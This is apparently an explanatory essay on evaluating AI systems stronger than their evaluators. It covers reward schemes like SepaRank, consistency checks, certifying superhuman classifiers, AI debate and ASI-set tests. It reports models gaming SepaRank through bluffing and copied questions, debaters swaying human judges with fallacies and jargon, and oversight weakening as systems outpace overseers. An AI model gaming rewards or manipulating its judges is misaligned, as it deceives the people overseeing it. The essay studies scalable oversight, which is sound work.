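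Han and colleagues expect the ability to understand other agents to go with general intelligence. It probably does to some extent, since a model that can identify why a puzzle misleads others can both solve it and write more like it. But a good poker player can predict rivals well without knowing any physics. SepaRank's score mixes the two abilities, and its extra reward for false commitments gives bluffing more weight. For programs, this is easy to fix by running the program and marking solvers against its real output. There is no such easy fix for open questions in English, so the score depends on other models' answers, as in peer prediction.

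Models can also benefit from copying each other's questions. According to the summary, duplicates rose from 3% of the English questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five, as models reused questions that had split the panel before.

SepaRank also handles a very large lead badly. If only the strongest model can answer a question, the five solvers all report about 50% and the question earns nothing, so that model can earn a proposer's reward only by separating weaker models from each other. Scoring in standard deviations also limits its measured lead, because the best of 11 models can't be more than about 3.2 standard deviations above the average of all 11. Deviation IQ has the same problem. Han and colleagues suggest another version, in which two proposers compete to split the same panel and the winner gains Elo-style points. That would remove the limit on the measured lead,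 but the strongest model would still have to win by writing questions that separate weaker models.

### Contradictions that prove an error

Someone who can't judge either of two answers may still see that they can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a test. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, since a team has to get through the group stage to win. In general, the tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way.

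The first tests used chess, where programs play above human level. Leela Chess Zero gives each position a value from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the value should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's values for the original and rotated boards differed by more than 0.05 in about 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

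Another check compares Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move, which should be almost the same. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% before the recommended move to 0% after it. The move allowed White to checkmate. A beginner could have noticed the contradiction without finding the checkmate.

For forecasting, the team tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are far weaker than today's systems. The table shows how often each model clearly broke a rule.

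| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of two events both happening must be the same whichever event you start from. Suppose a model gives event B a 20% chance, and A a 90% chance if B happens. The chance of both is then 18%. If the model also gives A a 50% chance, and B a 10% chance if A happens, the chance of both is 5%, so its estimates are inconsistent. GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor at following the simpler rules but only slightly better at following this one.

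The legal test used the records of 1,560 criminal suspects. A suspect who is refused bail should not be granted it if his record were worse. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule in 78 cases, or 5%. A judge could use such a result without settling who ought to get bail, which people often dispute.

A contradiction proves that the system made an error, but consistent answers can still be false. A program that answers 50% to every question about probability perfectly obeys Bayes' rule and the rules on opposites and rewording, yet its answers give no information about the events in question. A program that refuses bail to everyone is also perfectly consistent, even though it ignores the differences between defendants.

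Improving on one check may not help with the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, clear violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka, Tramèr and others later measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a forecaster's contradictory odds, and found that more consistent language models also tended to forecast more accurately. Consistency can therefore give a hint of accuracy before the events happen. It would be a weaker sign of accuracy if developers trained a model specifically to pass the checks.

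Stronger systems contradict themselves less often, so testers have to search harder for contradictions. Letting the chess engine Leela examine eight times as many positions per move cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved positions to trigger failures found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

The number of contradictions isn't a measure of ability, though. Fluri and colleagues found that the consistency of different chess programs doesn't necessarily match their playing strength. Leela makes mistakes that humans can point out, but it would still beat any of them at chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that obvious errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

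### When a model beats the people who labelled the test

Contradictions between people are also informative, because if two people give a sentence different labels and only one label can be right, at least one of them is wrong. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use this to show that a model is more accurate than the average person who labelled a test, even though nobody knows the true labels.

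The first step is to find an upper limit for human accuracy. If two people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of items, so they must agree on at least 81%. It follows that if they agree on only 81%, they can't both be more than 90% accurate. For a larger group,

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{average agreement}}$$

It is enough that one person's being right never makes another less likely to be right, even if their errors aren't fully independent. This usually holds, because items that are easy for one person tend to be easy for others. It can fail if people have complementary skills, so that one tends to be right where another is wrong.

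The second step is to find a lower limit for the model's accuracy. Suppose the majority label is right on 95 of 100 sentences, and the model matches it on 92 of those. On the other five, the model gives the true label three times and repeats the majority's mistake twice. It agrees with the majority on 94 sentences but is right on 95, so its agreement with people is lower than its accuracy.

If the model had repeated the mistake four times and been right once, it would have agreed with the majority on 96 sentences but been right on only 93. The method therefore assumes that where the majority is wrong, the model gives the true label at least as often as any particular wrong label. If both assumptions hold, a model that agrees with the majority at a rate above the limit on human accuracy must be more accurate than the average labeller.

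The researchers tested the assumptions on 100 images where workers had to name the most common colour or shape among 20 to 40 objects. Counting gave the true answers, and both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results on three language tasks.

| Task | Upper limit for the average person | Best model's agreement with people | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
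| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.9% to 96.0% | 97.1% | at least 62% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 87.9% to 90.4% | 91.9% | at least 99.99% |
| How positive is a film review, on five levels? | 66.0% to 79.0% | 59.1% | none |

(The higher limit counts each person as agreeing perfectly with himself, which matters when only three or five people label each item. The lower one leaves this out and is only approximate. The confidence figures use the lower one.)

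The best models passed the first two tasks, and no model passed the third. The first result is weak, partly because that task had only 1,821 items while the second had 10,000.

The assumption about the model is the most questionable, because these models learned from labels written by similar people and may have picked up the same mistakes. The image results can't settle whether this happened with sentences, since a program that counts coloured objects may be unlikely to make the same errors as a person. Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers, but this isn't possible when no one knows any of the answers.

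Even a sound certificate shows only that the model beats the average labeller, not that it beats the best one or the majority. As on a miskeyed benchmark, a perfect model would lose points wherever the majority is wrong. In the example, it would agree with the majority on 95 sentences, while the model that was right on 95 agreed on 94, so the method can hardly distinguish the two models.

### Debate before a weaker judge

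In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long argument alone might recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a partial success. A strong model answered a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed the first model's argument without a critic.

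The researchers scored judges by how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge who approved everything would score badly. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. It had no real effect for the other two pairs, where the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points.

Where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%. Despite this gap in ability, the critic improved the judge's score by 14 points.

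Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These claims were often easy to check, such as a claim that the proposed program fails on a particular input. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good criticism provided nearly all the benefit. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of when debate works as a hypothesis.

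*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used 369 human judges. Each read one debate between AI systems about a detective story with a known culprit. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, so they relied on the two sides' accounts. In most of the debates, one side tried to persuade the judge by leaning on first impressions, padding its argument, reasoning fallaciously or using jargon.

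These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers gave them to accusers of innocent suspects as often as to accusers of culprits, so the shift rewarded manipulation rather than truth. None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself.

The study probably overstates the danger in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the manipulation, which debate is supposed to allow. But a powerful system trying to win would also select whatever rhetoric worked.

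The two studies are compatible. A weak judge benefits from hearing about a flaw he can check, but he can be manipulated when he has to rely on how convincing each side sounds. Questions about long-term policy involve some points he can check and some he can't.

### Letting the stronger mind write the test

The essay *Measuring ASI* proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far above human level, should set a test for people, much as adults set tests for children, who know less. Human experts must be unable to answer the questions even with their usual tools, the answers must be easy to verify once revealed, and the system must have the answer key. A later addition by the same author requires the system to be able to solve its own test without the key. Otherwise it could win by multiplying two primes, as in the duel.

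When the idea was tried on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini invented a 20-word sentence and asked people to reconstruct it from the first letters of the words, the Scrabble score and the sum of the character codes. Many other sentences could fit those clues, so solvers would again have to guess which one Gemini had in mind. Opus listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but found while writing the answer key that the first word broke the rule it stated.

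Both models said they were not superintelligent, and their test results are consistent with this. But passing would be less conclusive than the essay claims. A system could pass by asking people whether an open conjecture is true, then revealing an unpublished proof that Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra's results on Erdős's problems come close to meeting these conditions, and they show exceptional ability in mathematics without showing that a system is far smarter than people in general. The essay also requires answers that people can verify, so it extends the use of proofs to questions the system chooses itself but provides no method for questions whose answers people can't check.

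### As the gap widens

Debate will probably become less reliable as the debaters become more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of contest between a system and its overseer. At a fixed gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate. But in all four contests, the overseer succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

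Contests whose rules determine the result can keep measuring ability however far systems surpass humans. The people running them need to understand only the rules, and the scale continues upwards as long as some other system is strong enough to win an occasional game. Consistency checks can also prove errors at any level of ability, because a person only has to understand how two questions are related, but they don't measure how able the system is. When a system advises on a choice between two pension plans, no rule determines which plan is better. A tester can still look for contradictions in the advice, but finding none would be weak evidence that the advice is good.
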